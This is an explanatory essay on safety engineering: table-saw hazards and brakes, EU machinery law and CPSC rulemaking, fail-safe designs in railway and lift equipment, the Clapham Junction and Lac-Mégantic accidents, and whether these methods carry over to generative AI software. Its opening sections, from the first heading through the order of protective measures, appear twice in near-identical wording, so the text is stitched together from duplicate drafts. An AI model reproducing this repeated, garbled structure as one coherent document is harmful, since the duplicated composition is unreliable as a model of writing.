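# Safety engineering of conventional tools, and whether it carries over to generative software

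## What does it mean for a tool to be safe?

Safety engineering aims to keep machines and other technical systems from hurting people. Its methods cover normal operation, broken parts and user mistakes, and engineers apply them to power tools, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Much of this practice is now part of technical standards and laws, which inspectors and certifying bodies enforce. Some researchers propose applying the same methods to artificial intelligence programs that write text or operate other software. Judging that proposal requires knowing fairly exactly what engineers mean by a safe tool.

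### Hazard, risk and safe state

A table saw is a convenient example. A motor spins a toothed circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes the wood into the blade by hand.

The blade is a hazard, which means a possible source of harm. Harm is injury or damage to health. These definitions are close to those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which will govern the design of machinery sold in the EU from 20 January 2027. A hazard exists whether or not anybody gets hurt. In its *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC*, written for the older law that the regulation replaces, the European Commission asks designers to count a blade as a hazard even when nobody can reach it, because covers come off, and a designer who has left the blade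 off the list of hazards will not think about what happens then.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A blade sealed inside a housing is still a hazard but carries almost no risk. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated both likelihood and severity for table saws in a proposed rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). It estimated that there were about 30 blade injuries for every 10,000 saws in use in 2021. A special study of 2017 estimated 2,800 amputations, or 10.7 percent of the injuries. Together, these figures imply roughly one amputation a year for every 3,000 saws. Several woodworkers objected that the agency should have expressed the risk per cut, because people make millions of cuts without incident. The agency replied that it had no adequate data on cuts. The objection is fair, since the agency's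 figure counts a saw in a busy workshop the same as one that sits unused.

A safe state is a condition of the system in which the hazard can do no harm. The saw is in a safe state when its blade is at rest. This takes time after the saw is switched off, because the blade coasts. In one accident the CPSC describes, an operator brushes debris off the table while the blade is still turning.

A safety function is an action by which a system removes or reduces a particular risk. For example, some table saws stop the blade when a finger touches it. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and the finger changes the signal, which triggers a brake. The European Union's definition adds that the risk may go up if a safety function fails. Running the motor is not a safety function by this test, because a saw whose motor fails is useless but no more dangerous than before.

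The brake can also fail, and engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure is a breakdown from wear or chance, such as a cracked solder joint. It may affect one saw and not another, but engineers can measure its rate across many saws. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer sets the detection threshold too high for a very dry fingertip, every saw of that model will miss every such fingertip, even after its circuit board is replaced with a new one of the same design. The Machinery Regulation lists hardware faults and errors in the control logic separately, and requires that neither lead to a hazardous situation.

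### Safety and reliability

A tool is safe if it does not injure people and reliable if it keeps meeting its specification. The two properties often go together, but a tool can have either without the other.

A table saw in perfect working order can still injure its operator, because a blade that cuts wood also cuts fingers. According to the CPSC, US emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade-contact injuries a year between 2010 and 2021, nearly all of them to fingers and hands. The agency says these injuries can happen when the operator looks away, a glove catches on the teeth, or the workpiece is so small that the hand feeding it comes too close to the blade. Another common cause is kickback, in which the blade throws the wood back and the operator's hand falls or slides into the teeth. All of these accidents can happen with a saw that is working as specified, so a better motor or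 a longer-lasting bearing would have prevented few if any of the injuries.

SawStop, which makes saws with the electrical brake, warns that very wet wood, or wood that is both wet and pressure-treated, may conduct enough electricity to set off the brake. After each such stop, the user has to fit a new brake cartridge and check the blade. The University of Texas' *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*, a reference page on one model, lists a standard cartridge at 69 dollars and notes that the saw itself is not damaged. Somebody who cut wet timber all day would call this a terrible saw because it would keep interrupting the work, but it would hurt nobody, since every false alarm ends with the blade at rest. The false alarms are also systematic, because the same wood will trip the same brake again.

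Reliability still matters to safety. The brake has to work when a finger touches the blade, so a safety function must be reliable even where the rest of the tool need not be. Reliability also affects safety less directly, because false alarms can give users a reason to turn the brake off. SawStop provides a bypass mode that does this so that users can cut conductive material. People who commented on the CPSC's proposal predicted that users would bypass such brakes to avoid false alarms. The CPSC answered that most would have little reason to, because the brake does not interfere with normal use. That is plausible for dry wood, but SawStop itself suggests bypass mode for wet wood, and the saw then protects the user no better than one without a brake.

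### The order of protective measures

Designers of machinery do not choose freely among ways of reducing a risk. Section 1.1.2 of Annex III to the European Union's regulation lists three principles and requires the manufacturer to apply them "in the order given":

1. "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks" through the design and construction of the machine itself;
2. take protective measures, such as guards, against the risks that design cannot eliminate;
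3. inform users of the risks that remain, and specify any training or protective equipment they need.

The older directive asked manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", so the new wording puts somewhat more weight on eliminating the hazard. The method is otherwise unchanged. In its *Guide*, the Commission explains that a manufacturer must do all it can through design before turning to guards, and all it can with guards before relying on warnings. That explanation is still the one to use, because the Commission has not yet replaced it. By November 2026 it had published only four chapters of a new guide, none of them on this section, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a summary by the software vendor IBF Solutions.

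For a saw, safe design comes first. The Commission's examples of safe design include placing dangerous parts where nobody can reach them, reducing the speed and power of moving parts, and making the machine stable by its shape and weight. A saw designer can put the motor, the drive and the lower half of the blade inside the body, and can give the saw a base that keeps it from tipping. On some saws a mechanical feed carries the wood, so the operator's hands need not come near the teeth. But design cannot remove the hazard of the blade from the usual hand-fed saw, because some length of moving blade must stay exposed to cut the wood.

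Guarding deals with the exposed length of the blade. Where an operator must have access to a moving part, the regulation calls for fixed or interlocked guards over the sections that do no work and adjustable guards over the section that does. A table saw typically has a blade guard, which is a barrier around the teeth, and a riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that stops the two halves of the plank from closing on it and causing kickback. The brake belongs at this stage too, although it reduces the severity of contact rather than its likelihood. When CPSC staff pushed a conductive rubber probe into the blade of a SawStop saw, the brake limited the cuts to between 1.5 and 2.8 millimeters, less than the depth of about 4 millimeters at which a cut in a finger becomes a complicated injury.

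Warnings address the hazards that the design does not remove. A violent kickback may still cause a serious wound on a saw with a brake, because cuts get deeper as the hand moves faster. The instructions therefore tell the user to keep the guard on whenever possible, even with the brake active. They also tell the user to protect eyes and ears.

The order matters because each step down relies more on the user. Eliminating the hazard requires nothing of the user, while a guard protects only while it is in place. The CPSC points out that a warning does not itself keep anyone away from the blade, so the user has to learn of the danger, accept the advice, and follow it even when tired or under stress. Guards also depend partly on the user's behavior. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, analyzed 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws with modern modular guards.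 More than half of those users had removed the guard before the accident, which users commonly do to see the cut better.

The trade group and the CPSC disagree about how much the modern guards help. The 2017 special study found that a blade injury was about seven times as likely on a saw with the older type of guard, which the trade group took as evidence that the newer type works. The CPSC preferred its figures for 2010 to 2021, which show no statistically significant decline in injuries even though saws with modular guards became the majority. I think the agency has the better argument, since a sevenfold difference should have been visible in the totals, but its analysis did not account for changes in how much people used their saws.

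## What does it mean for a tool to be safe?

Safety engineering aims to keep machines and other technical systems from hurting people. Its methods cover normal operation, part failures and user mistakes, and engineers apply them to power tools, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Technical standards and laws now include much of this practice, and inspectors and certifying bodies enforce them. Some researchers propose applying the same methods to artificial intelligence programs that write text or operate other software. Judging that proposal requires a fairly exact idea of what engineers mean when they call a tool safe.

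### Hazard, risk and safe state

A table saw, for example, has a motor-driven circular saw blade that sticks up through a table, and the operator pushes the wood into the blade by hand.

A blade is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, where harm is injury or damage to health. These definitions are close to those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which will govern the design of machinery sold in the EU from 20 January 2027. A hazard exists whether or not anybody gets hurt. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC*, which explains the law that the regulation replaces, asks designers to count a blade as a hazard even when nobody can reach it. This is useful because covers come off, and a designer who has left the blade off the list of hazards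 will not think about what happens then.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A blade sealed inside a housing is still a hazard but carries almost no risk. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gathered figures on both parts of the risk for a proposed rule on table saws. The proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), estimates about 30 blade injuries in 2021 for every 10,000 saws in use. A special study of the year 2017 put amputations at 2,800, or 10.7 percent of the injuries, which works out at roughly one amputation a year for every 3,000 saws. Several commenters argued that the agency should have expressed the risk per cut, because people make millions of cuts without incident. The agency replied that it had no adequate data on cuts. The objection is fair, since the agency's figure counts a saw in a busy workshop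 the same as one that sits unused.

A safe state is a condition of the system in which the hazard can do no harm. For the saw, this means the blade is at rest. Switching the saw off does not make it safe immediately, because the blade coasts. The CPSC describes an accident in which an operator brushes debris off the table while the blade is still turning.

A safety function is an action by which a system removes or reduces a particular risk. Some table saws, for example, have a brake that stops the blade when a finger touches it. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and the finger changes that signal, which triggers the brake. The European Union's definition adds that the risk may go up if a safety function fails. By this test, running the motor is not a safety function, because the saw is no more dangerous when the motor fails.

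The brake itself can fail, and engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure is a breakdown from wear or chance, such as a cracked solder joint. It affects some saws and not others, at a rate engineers can measure across many saws. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer sets the detection threshold too high for a very dry fingertip, every saw of that model will miss every such fingertip, and installing a new circuit board of the same design won't fix the problem. The Machinery Regulation lists hardware faults and errors in the control logic as separate items, and allows neither to lead to a hazardous situation.

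### Safety and reliability

A tool is safe if it does not injure people, and reliable if it keeps doing what its specification calls for. The two properties often go together, but a tool can have either without the other.

A table saw in perfect working order cuts a finger as easily as it cuts pine. According to the CPSC, US emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade-contact injuries a year between 2010 and 2021. The agency says these can happen when an operator looks away, a glove catches on the teeth, or a workpiece is so small that the hand feeding it comes too close to the blade. In another common case, kickback, the wood jerks suddenly and the operator's hand falls into the blade. None of these accidents requires a fault in the saw, so a better motor or a longer-lasting bearing would have prevented few if any of the injuries.

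SawStop, which makes saws with the electrical brake, warns that very wet wood, or wood that is both wet and pressure-treated, may conduct enough electricity to set off the brake. After each such stop, the user has to fit a new brake cartridge and check the blade. The University of Texas' *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*, a reference page on one model, lists a standard cartridge at 69 dollars and notes that the stop does not damage the saw itself. Someone who cut wet timber all day would call this a terrible saw because it would keep interrupting the work. The false alarms would hurt nobody, though, since each one stops the blade. They are also systematic, because the same wood will trip the same brake again.

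A saw's brake has to work when a finger touches the blade, so the reliability of a safety function matters a great deal even where the reliability of the rest of the tool does not. False alarms can also make a saw less safe indirectly, by giving users a reason to turn the brake off. SawStop provides a bypass mode that does this so that users can cut conductive material. Commenters on the proposed rule predicted that users would bypass such brakes to avoid false alarms. The CPSC answered that most would have little reason to, because it did not expect the brake to interfere with normal use. That is plausible for dry wood, but SawStop itself suggests the bypass for very wet wood, and the blade is then as unprotected as on a saw without the brake.

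### The order of protective measures

Designers of machinery do not choose freely among ways of reducing a risk. Section 1.1.2 of Annex III to the European Union's regulation lists three principles, which the manufacturer must apply "in the order given":

1. "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks" through the design and construction of the machine itself;
2. take protective measures, such as guards, against the risks that design cannot eliminate;
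3. inform users of the risks that remain, and specify any training or protective equipment they need.

The older directive asked manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", so the new wording puts somewhat more weight on eliminating the hazard. The method is otherwise the same. The Commission's *Guide* explains that a manufacturer must exhaust design options before turning to guards, and exhaust guarding options before relying on warnings. By November 2026 the Commission had published only four chapters of a replacement guide, none on this section, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a software vendor's summary of the work.

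The first step in making a saw safe is its design. The Commission's examples of safe design include placing dangerous parts where nobody can reach them, reducing the speed and power of moving parts, and making the machine stable by its shape and weight. A saw designer can enclose the motor, the drive and the lower half of the blade in the body, and give the saw a base that does not tip. Some saws feed the wood mechanically, so hands need not come near the teeth. But on the usual hand-fed saw, some of the moving blade must stay exposed to cut the wood, so design cannot remove that hazard.

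Guarding reduces the risk from the exposed length of the blade. Where an operator must have access to a moving part, the regulation calls for fixed or interlocked guards over the sections that do no work and adjustable guards over the section that does. A modern table saw has a blade guard, a barrier around the teeth, and a riving knife, a curved plate that stops the two halves of the plank from closing on the blade and causing kickback. The brake also belongs at this stage, though it reduces the severity of contact rather than its likelihood. When CPSC staff pushed a conductive rubber probe into the blade of a SawStop saw, the brake limited the cuts to depths of 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters. UL, a standards organization, sets the boundary between simple and complex finger wounds at 4 millimeters below the surface of the skin.

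Warnings cover the remaining risks. A saw with a brake may still cause a serious wound during a violent kickback, because cuts get deeper as the hand moves faster. SawStop advises customers to use a blade guard whenever possible, whether or not the saw has a brake, and the University of Texas page repeats this advice. The instructions for any saw will also include wearing eye and ear protection.

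The order matters because each step down relies more on the user. If the hazard is gone, the user doesn't have to do anything. A guard protects only while it is in place. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, analyzed 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws with the newer, modular type of guard. More than half of those users had removed the guard before the accident. A warning, as the CPSC points out, does not keep anyone away from the blade, so the user has to learn of the danger, accept the advice, and follow it just as well when tired or under stress.

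The agency and the trade group disagree about how much modular guards help. The 2017 special study found that a blade injury was about seven times as likely on a saw with the older type of guard as on one with a modular guard, and the trade group argued that even this study underrated modular guards. The agency gave more weight to its figures for 2010 to 2021, which show no statistically significant decline in injuries even though saws with modular guards became the majority. The agency's argument seems stronger, since a sevenfold difference should have appeared in the totals, but its analysis did not account for changes in how much people used their saws.

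The order ranks measures but does not determine how much a society should pay for them. The CPSC's proposal would in effect have required a brake or similar device on every table saw, and the agency expected the price of the cheapest models to more than double, to 400 dollars or more. It withdrew the proposal in September 2025 (CPSC, 2025) and has since said that the rule would have imposed a single patented technology and created a monopoly. But the 2023 text set a maximum depth of cut and did not specify how saws had to meet it. The worry still had some basis, because a US trade tribunal had already barred a rival saw from Bosch for infringing SawStop's patents.

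### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

A tool is safe or unsafe for a particular use, and the law requires the manufacturer to define that use. Intended use means using the tool according to the manufacturer's instructions. Its limits include the materials a saw can cut and the largest workpiece it can take, so a saw for wood need not be safe for cutting steel.

The designer's duty also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Union defines as use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". In the *Guide*, the Commission accepts that no manufacturer can foresee everything, but it expects manufacturers to learn from past use of similar machines, accident investigations and knowledge of human behavior. It borrows a list of examples from the standard ISO 12100, including carelessness, reflex movements when something goes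 wrong, taking the easiest way through a task, pressure to keep the machine running, and the behavior of children.

Some cuts on a table saw are impossible with the blade guard on, so removing it for those cuts may be part of the intended use. Leaving it off afterwards because refitting it is a nuisance is foreseeable misuse. The designer probably doesn't have to consider someone using the saw to trim a hedge.

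Many hobbyists and professional woodworkers told the CPSC that this makes the wrong party responsible, and that users should apply common sense and be free to accept the risk in exchange for a cheaper saw. The agency answered that a user who works without every safety device is not necessarily negligent or ignorant, and that distraction and kickback affect careful people too. Another argument for holding the designer responsible is that, if the instructions alone set the limits of responsibility, a manufacturer could reduce its duties by printing more prohibitions instead of designing a safer machine. The regulation rules this out by requiring manufacturers to construct the machine so as to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Guards, for instance, must not be easy to bypass. Here too, the Commission puts technical measures first and uses warnings for the risks that remain.

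### From saws to generative systems

The next two questions are how engineers make tools safe in practice, especially when parts break and people make mistakes, and whether the same methods work for generative systems. A generative system is software, such as a language model, whose possible outputs nobody can list in advance. An agent is a generative system that takes actions through other software or machines.

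*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats AI safety as part of safety engineering and draws lessons from airplanes and nuclear power plants. European law now does something similar, but more narrowly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 2026 moves the technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine into the Machinery Regulation, with the details due by August 2028. Such an AI, for example a camera system that detects a person near a blade, has a known hazard to watch for and a known safe state to bring about. A language model that answers questions from the public starts with neither, yet the regulation's risk assessment begins by setting the machine's limits and identifying its hazards. Whether safety engineering carries over to generative software depends mainly on whether designers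 can take these steps for software with open-ended output, or can manage without them.

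## How is a device built so that a broken part leaves it safe?

The designer of a fail-safe device has to know in advance which state is safe and which failures to expect. The designer then usually makes the dangerous state depend on a continuous supply of something, such as electric current or air pressure. If the supply stops for any reason, the device goes to its safe state.

Some force has to move the device once the supply has gone, and engineers mostly use gravity or a spring. *Fail Safe* (Hadaway, 1967), a paper for railway signal engineers, compares two kinds of semaphore signal, in which a wire moves a pivoted arm. In the better kind, the arm points upward for "clear" and falls to "danger" under its own weight if the wire snaps. In the other, the arm points downward for "clear", so a counterweight has to lift it back to "danger" through a connecting rod. Both are safe if the wire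 breaks, but a broken rod can leave the downward arm showing a false "clear".

### The air brake, the track circuit, the lift and the fuse

In early train air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to push the brake shoes against the wheels. If the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brake was useless, as the history site Railway Wonders of the World explains. George Westinghouse, an American engineer, reversed the arrangement in the early 1870s. His automatic brake stops the whole train if air escapes or the cars separate, according to *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, a page by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

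The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* explains how modern train air brakes work. A compressor on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train at about 90 pounds per square inch, and each car has its own reservoir of air. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. A valve on each car responds to the drop in pressure by letting air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder, which presses the shoes against the wheels. To release the brakes, the driver restores the pressure. A burst hose also lets air out of the pipe, so it applies the brakes too. But the braking force comes from stored air, so the brakes hold only as long as that air lasts. Heavy trucks avoid this limit by using springs to apply their parking brakes.

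The track circuit, which detects whether a train is on a section of line, came out of a similar reversal. In 1870 the inventor William Robinson installed an automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. The wheels of a train pushed a lever at the start of the section, which closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger, and a lever further on cleared it again. The railway was satisfied. According to the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), Robinson then looked for weak points and found three ways to get a false "clear":

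- The train could break in two, and the front half would clear the signal while the rear half still stood on the line.
- A train could enter from a siding without touching the first lever.
- A wire could break or the battery could run down, and the signal would then never go to danger.

The account is largely Robinson's own and flatters him, but these faults follow from the wiring, whoever noticed them first.

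In his new design, which he patented in 1872, the current runs through the rails. A battery feeds the two rails at one end of an insulated section, and a relay connects them at the other. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed and that opens when the current stops. While the section is empty, the current keeps the relay closed, and the relay passes the power that holds the signal at clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current takes this path instead of going through the relay. The relay opens and the signal drops to danger. A dead battery, a broken wire or a broken rail has the same effect.

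The track circuit can also fail dangerously. Hadaway pointed out that dirty or rusty rails can prevent good contact with the wheels, so the relay may stay closed even when a train is on the section. This mainly affects little-used track. The remedies he listed include coating the rails with stainless steel, using a higher voltage, and scheduling regular trains to keep the rails clean.

A lift has several fail-safe parts. A spring applies the brake on the motor and an electromagnet holds it off, so a power cut stops the car. The safety gear stops the car if it falls. In the earliest designs, the tension of the rope held a spring back, and if the rope broke, the spring pushed catches into the guide rails at the sides of the shaft. Modern safety gear responds to speed instead. A separate thin rope runs with the car and turns a wheel called the governor. If the car descends too fast, the governor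 grips this rope, and the rope pulls wedges on the car against the guide rails. This covers more failures, because a car can run too fast with all its main ropes intact. But the safety gear now needs the governor rope, so designers add a switch that stops the lift when that rope breaks or goes slack.

A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current passes through it, which cuts off the current. It needs no separate power source, because the excess current provides the heat. A fuse that breaks from age also cuts off the current. The most dangerous failure happens when someone replaces the fuse with one rated too high or with ordinary wire.

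Signal engineers also used fuses to expose insulation faults. Hadaway described cables with an earthed lead sheath around the wires. If the insulation on the feed wire failed, current flowed to the sheath and blew a fuse, which cut off the signal's power and turned the signal red. He preferred this to equipment that only measured the state of the insulation, because such faults came and went, and maintenance staff were tempted to assume that a fault had cleared itself. A blown fuse might delay trains, but somebody had to deal with it immediately.

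### The faults of a stop button

Robinson's search for weak points was an informal version of failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and the effect of each failure, and ask whether anyone would notice it.

On some machines, the motor gets its power through a large relay that stays closed only while its coil has current. A stop button can cut off that current in two ways. A normally closed button carries the coil's current until somebody presses it, which breaks the circuit. A normally open button carries no current until somebody presses it, which energizes another relay that cuts off the coil.

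| Fault | Normally closed button | Normally open button |
|---|---|---|
| A wire to the button breaks | The coil loses its current and the motor stops. Safe, and obvious at once. | The motor keeps running, and pressing the button does nothing. Dangerous and hidden. |
| The button's contacts weld together | Pressing the button does nothing. Dangerous and hidden. | The contacts can weld only during a press, so the motor has already stopped, and it will not restart. Safe and obvious. |
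| The button's two wires touch (a short circuit) | Current bypasses the button, so pressing it does nothing. Dangerous and hidden. | The effect is the same as a press, and the motor stops. Safe and obvious. |

The normally open button is safe in two of the three cases, but designers use normally closed contacts for stop buttons, including emergency stops, because the faults are not equally likely. Hadaway regarded broken wires, bad connections and loss of supply as the most common failures, and unwanted connections between circuits as less likely. He gave no failure rates, so this ranking is an experienced engineer's judgment.

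He made a similar comparison for a railway signal by drawing the circuit a designer might choose if the only aim were to save power. He called this circuit "quite impracticable" because a broken wire in it could give a false green. But stray current would turn its signal red, whereas in the conventional circuit stray current can keep the signal green. Making a circuit fail-safe against some faults therefore makes it vulnerable to others, which the designer has to prevent by different means.

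Some of these methods are simple. In many stop buttons, the plunger forces the contacts apart directly, which can break a light weld. British signal engineers made one contact of each pair out of carbon, so that a fault current could not weld them together. Keeping a stop button's two wires in separate insulation makes a short circuit between them less likely.

Hidden faults need more attention than obvious ones. A machine with a welded stop button runs as it did before, so nobody has a reason to repair it until someone presses the button and the motor keeps going. The main relay can also weld shut, and then neither type of button will stop the motor.

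The common solution is to duplicate the parts and make them check each other. The stop button has two normally closed contacts, each feeding its own relay. The motor's power passes through both relays in series, so if one welds shut, the other still stops the motor at the next press. Without the checks, the weld would stay hidden and the machine would go back to work with only one working relay.

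The check prevents this. Each relay has an extra contact, linked mechanically to its main contacts, that can close only when the main contacts have opened. The start button works only if both extra contacts are closed. If one relay's main contacts weld shut, its extra contact stays open and the machine will not restart, so somebody has to find out why. A short circuit across one of the stop button's contacts is detected the same way, because the relay it feeds stays closed when the button is pressed.

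This check happens only when the machine stops. If the machine runs for months without stopping, one relay may fail unnoticed until the other fails too, so operators need to test the button at intervals. A common-cause failure, such as a power surge that welds both relays at once, would also defeat the arrangement.

### Clapham Junction

A failure mode and effects analysis usually starts from the parts on the drawing, but a wire that was no longer supposed to be in the circuit caused the accident near Clapham Junction station in London.

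On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one and then struck a third, killing 35 people and injuring nearly 500. The official inquiry, Hidden's *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), found that the signal behind the stationary train had failed to turn red.

The signal was new. Two weeks earlier, a technician had rewired its circuit so that the current passed through an additional relay, which would open when a train entered the track just beyond the signal. He should have disconnected both ends of the old wire, which bypassed that relay, but he left one end attached to a fuse. He took the other end off its terminal and pushed it aside, but did not cut it back, tape it or tie it out of the way. The day before the accident, he disturbed the wires while replacing a neighboring relay. The bare end of the old wire moved back against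 its former terminal, so current could reach the signal without passing through the new relay.

The new relay worked. When engineers looked through its glass case after the accident, they saw that it had opened, as it should with a train on the line. But the circuit to the signal still had voltage, which disappeared each time a supervisor pushed the old wire away from the terminal. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, one that leaves the system dangerous, as opposed to a right-side failure, which leaves it safe.

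The fault was also hard to notice. The signal still turned red, but only after a train had traveled further along the line than it should have. Twenty-eight drivers passed the signal that morning before the driver of the stationary train, and none reported a problem. One expert witness suggested at first that some of them should have, but Hidden preferred the evidence of a signal engineer who thought the lights they saw gave them no reason to.

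A wire count would have found the mistake. In a wire count, someone other than the installer checks that each terminal has the number of wires shown on the drawing. British Rail's instructions required this check, but nobody did it. Hidden also found that the technician had left old wires uncut and unsecured throughout his working life, and that such habits were widespread in the department. The accident resembles a systematic failure more than a random one, because the same way of working could have produced the same fault in other relay rooms.

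Signal engineers already knew about this weakness. Hadaway had warned two decades earlier that a stray current could make a conventional circuit unsafe, but he thought this was most likely to happen in the cables between the relay room and the track. He believed that the neat, visible wiring inside a relay room kept wires from touching. At Clapham Junction, the wires touched inside the relay room. The old insulation there was so brittle that technicians avoided pulling out redundant wires, so the work depended on cutting them back and securing them.

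The problem has not entirely gone away. In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch saw similarities between the causes of that accident and those of the earlier one at Clapham Junction, and expressed concern that the railway industry might be forgetting the lessons of the Clapham inquiry.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He stopped it with the automatic brakes, the kind Westinghouse invented. To hold it overnight, he applied seven hand brakes and the independent brakes, a separate system that acts only on the locomotives. He then released the automatic brakes.

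The independent brakes are not fail-safe. Air pressure pushes their shoes against the wheels, as on the early trains, so the brakes release when the air is lost. While an engine was running, its compressor replaced any air that leaked out. But the lead locomotive caught fire after the driver had left, and firefighters shut off its fuel. No other engine was running. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay in place. It had the following forces.

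| Braking force, in pounds | When parked | When the train began to roll |
|---|---|---|
| Hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Independent brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |

The train began to roll about an hour after the engine stopped. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the center of Lac-Mégantic, where the oil caught fire and 47 people died.

The automatic brakes did not come on, although a loss of air normally triggers them. Their valves do not respond to slow changes, because the pressure in the pipe always fluctuates somewhat. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the valves needed a fall of about 3 psi per minute, but this train was losing about 1 psi per minute, which was within industry norms. In a test on a single car, the investigators lowered the pressure by 80 psi over 75 minutes, and the brakes never engaged. Electronically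 controlled brakes, by contrast, apply when the pressure falls below 50 psi, however slowly it falls.

Another safeguard failed because of its wiring. The lead locomotive had a device that sounds an alarm and then applies the automatic brakes if the driver stops responding. Cutting the power to such a device usually applies the brakes too, and the firefighters switched off the locomotive's electrical breakers. But the device drew its power directly from the battery, so it stayed on and did not apply the brakes. No standard covered this wiring. On five of the eight company locomotives the investigators tested, switching off the breakers did not apply the brakes.

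The hand brakes needed no air, and the company's rules required them to hold the train on their own. The driver tested them with the independent brakes still on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes supplied only a third of the necessary force. The investigators estimated that he would have needed 18 to 26 hand brakes, depending on how hard he tightened each one. The company set a minimum of nine for a train of this length, though it also told crews to add more where conditions required.

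At Lac-Mégantic, the driver had released the fail-safe automatic brakes, and company instructions did not allow crews to set them again after a proper test of the hand brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thought that the automatic brakes, if set, would probably have held the train until morning, so the accident does not show that Westinghouse's principle failed. Seven of the 18 causes and contributing factors the Board listed concern the company's management or its regulator, so better brake valves would have addressed only part of the problem.

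### Different hazards and different safe states

The firefighters at Nantes put the engine into the safe state for a fire by cutting off its fuel, but this also stopped the air supply that kept the train from rolling. A state is safe only with respect to a particular hazard, and different hazards in the same system may require opposite conditions.

Whether an electric door lock should open or stay locked in a power cut depends on the hazard. If the hazard is a fire, the door should unlock so that people can get out. An electromagnet that holds the door shut only while it has current will do this. If the hazard is a thief, the door should stay locked, which engineers call fail-secure, and the designer can use a spring-loaded bolt that needs current to open. Many buildings need to guard against both, and a common solution is a bolt that stays locked from the outside in a power cut but opens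 from the inside with an ordinary handle. This does not work in a prison, where staff have to unlock the doors in a fire.

Some systems need power to stay in their safe state. A red signal lamp has to stay lit, and its filament can burn out. Hadaway described precautions such as spare filaments, standby batteries and a circuit that holds the previous signal at red if the lamp fails completely. Even then, the driver has to see the red light and act on it, so Hadaway considered a signal fully fail-safe only if it had a trainstop (an arm beside the track that applies the brakes of any train passing a red signal) or something equivalent.

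In many nuclear reactor designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel continues to produce heat afterwards, so the cooling has to keep working.

An aircraft in flight has no immediate safe state, since switching everything off would make it fall. It has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, at least until it can land. Designers achieve this mainly through redundancy. For example, an airliner with two engines can fly on one to a nearby airport. Redundancy helps less when the duplicate parts are likely to fail together.

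Some flight-control systems use three computers that make the same calculation. If one disagrees with the other two, the system disconnects it and continues with the remaining pair. If those two later disagree, the system cannot determine which is right, so an autopilot built this way switches itself off and the pilots take over. The comparison works well against random failures, which seldom affect two computers in the same way at the same time. It does not catch a programming mistake that all three share, because they will produce the same wrong answer. Some manufacturers therefore use different processors, or programs written by separate teams.

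## How do designers keep a tool from firing or starting by accident?

Fail-safe design protects people when a part breaks, but many accidents happen when a working tool starts or fires unintentionally. Designers try to prevent this by making the dangerous action depend on several conditions that a user can easily meet on purpose but that are unlikely to occur together by accident.

Extra conditions help most when they are independent, meaning that meeting one does not make the others more likely. Suppose a stray knock presses a machine's start button on one working day in a thousand, and a second button just as rarely. If the machine needs both and the presses are independent, it should start by accident on about one day in a million. But if the buttons are side by side, a knock that presses one will probably press the other, so the second button adds very little protection.

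### Motors and presses

A saw with an ordinary on-off switch can start by itself after a power cut. The operator may leave the switch on and begin changing the blade, and the motor then starts as soon as the power returns. A motor starter prevents this with a relay. Pressing the start button closes the relay, and one of the relay's contacts then keeps current flowing to its coil after the operator releases the button. A power cut opens the relay, including that contact, so when the power returns, no current can reach the coil until somebody presses the button again.

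The starter does not protect an operator whose hands are near the blade when a colleague presses the button. Maintenance workers therefore switch off the power and put their own padlock on the switch, so that only they can turn it back on.

A power press shapes metal between a moving slide and a fixed die, and on many presses the operator places each piece by hand. With a two-hand control, the slide closes only while the operator holds down two buttons, so neither hand can be in the die. Operators have found ways around this, such as taping one button down. Better controls require the operator to press both buttons within about half a second of each other and to release both before the next stroke. Designers also space or shield the buttons so that the operator cannot press both with the hand and elbow of one arm.

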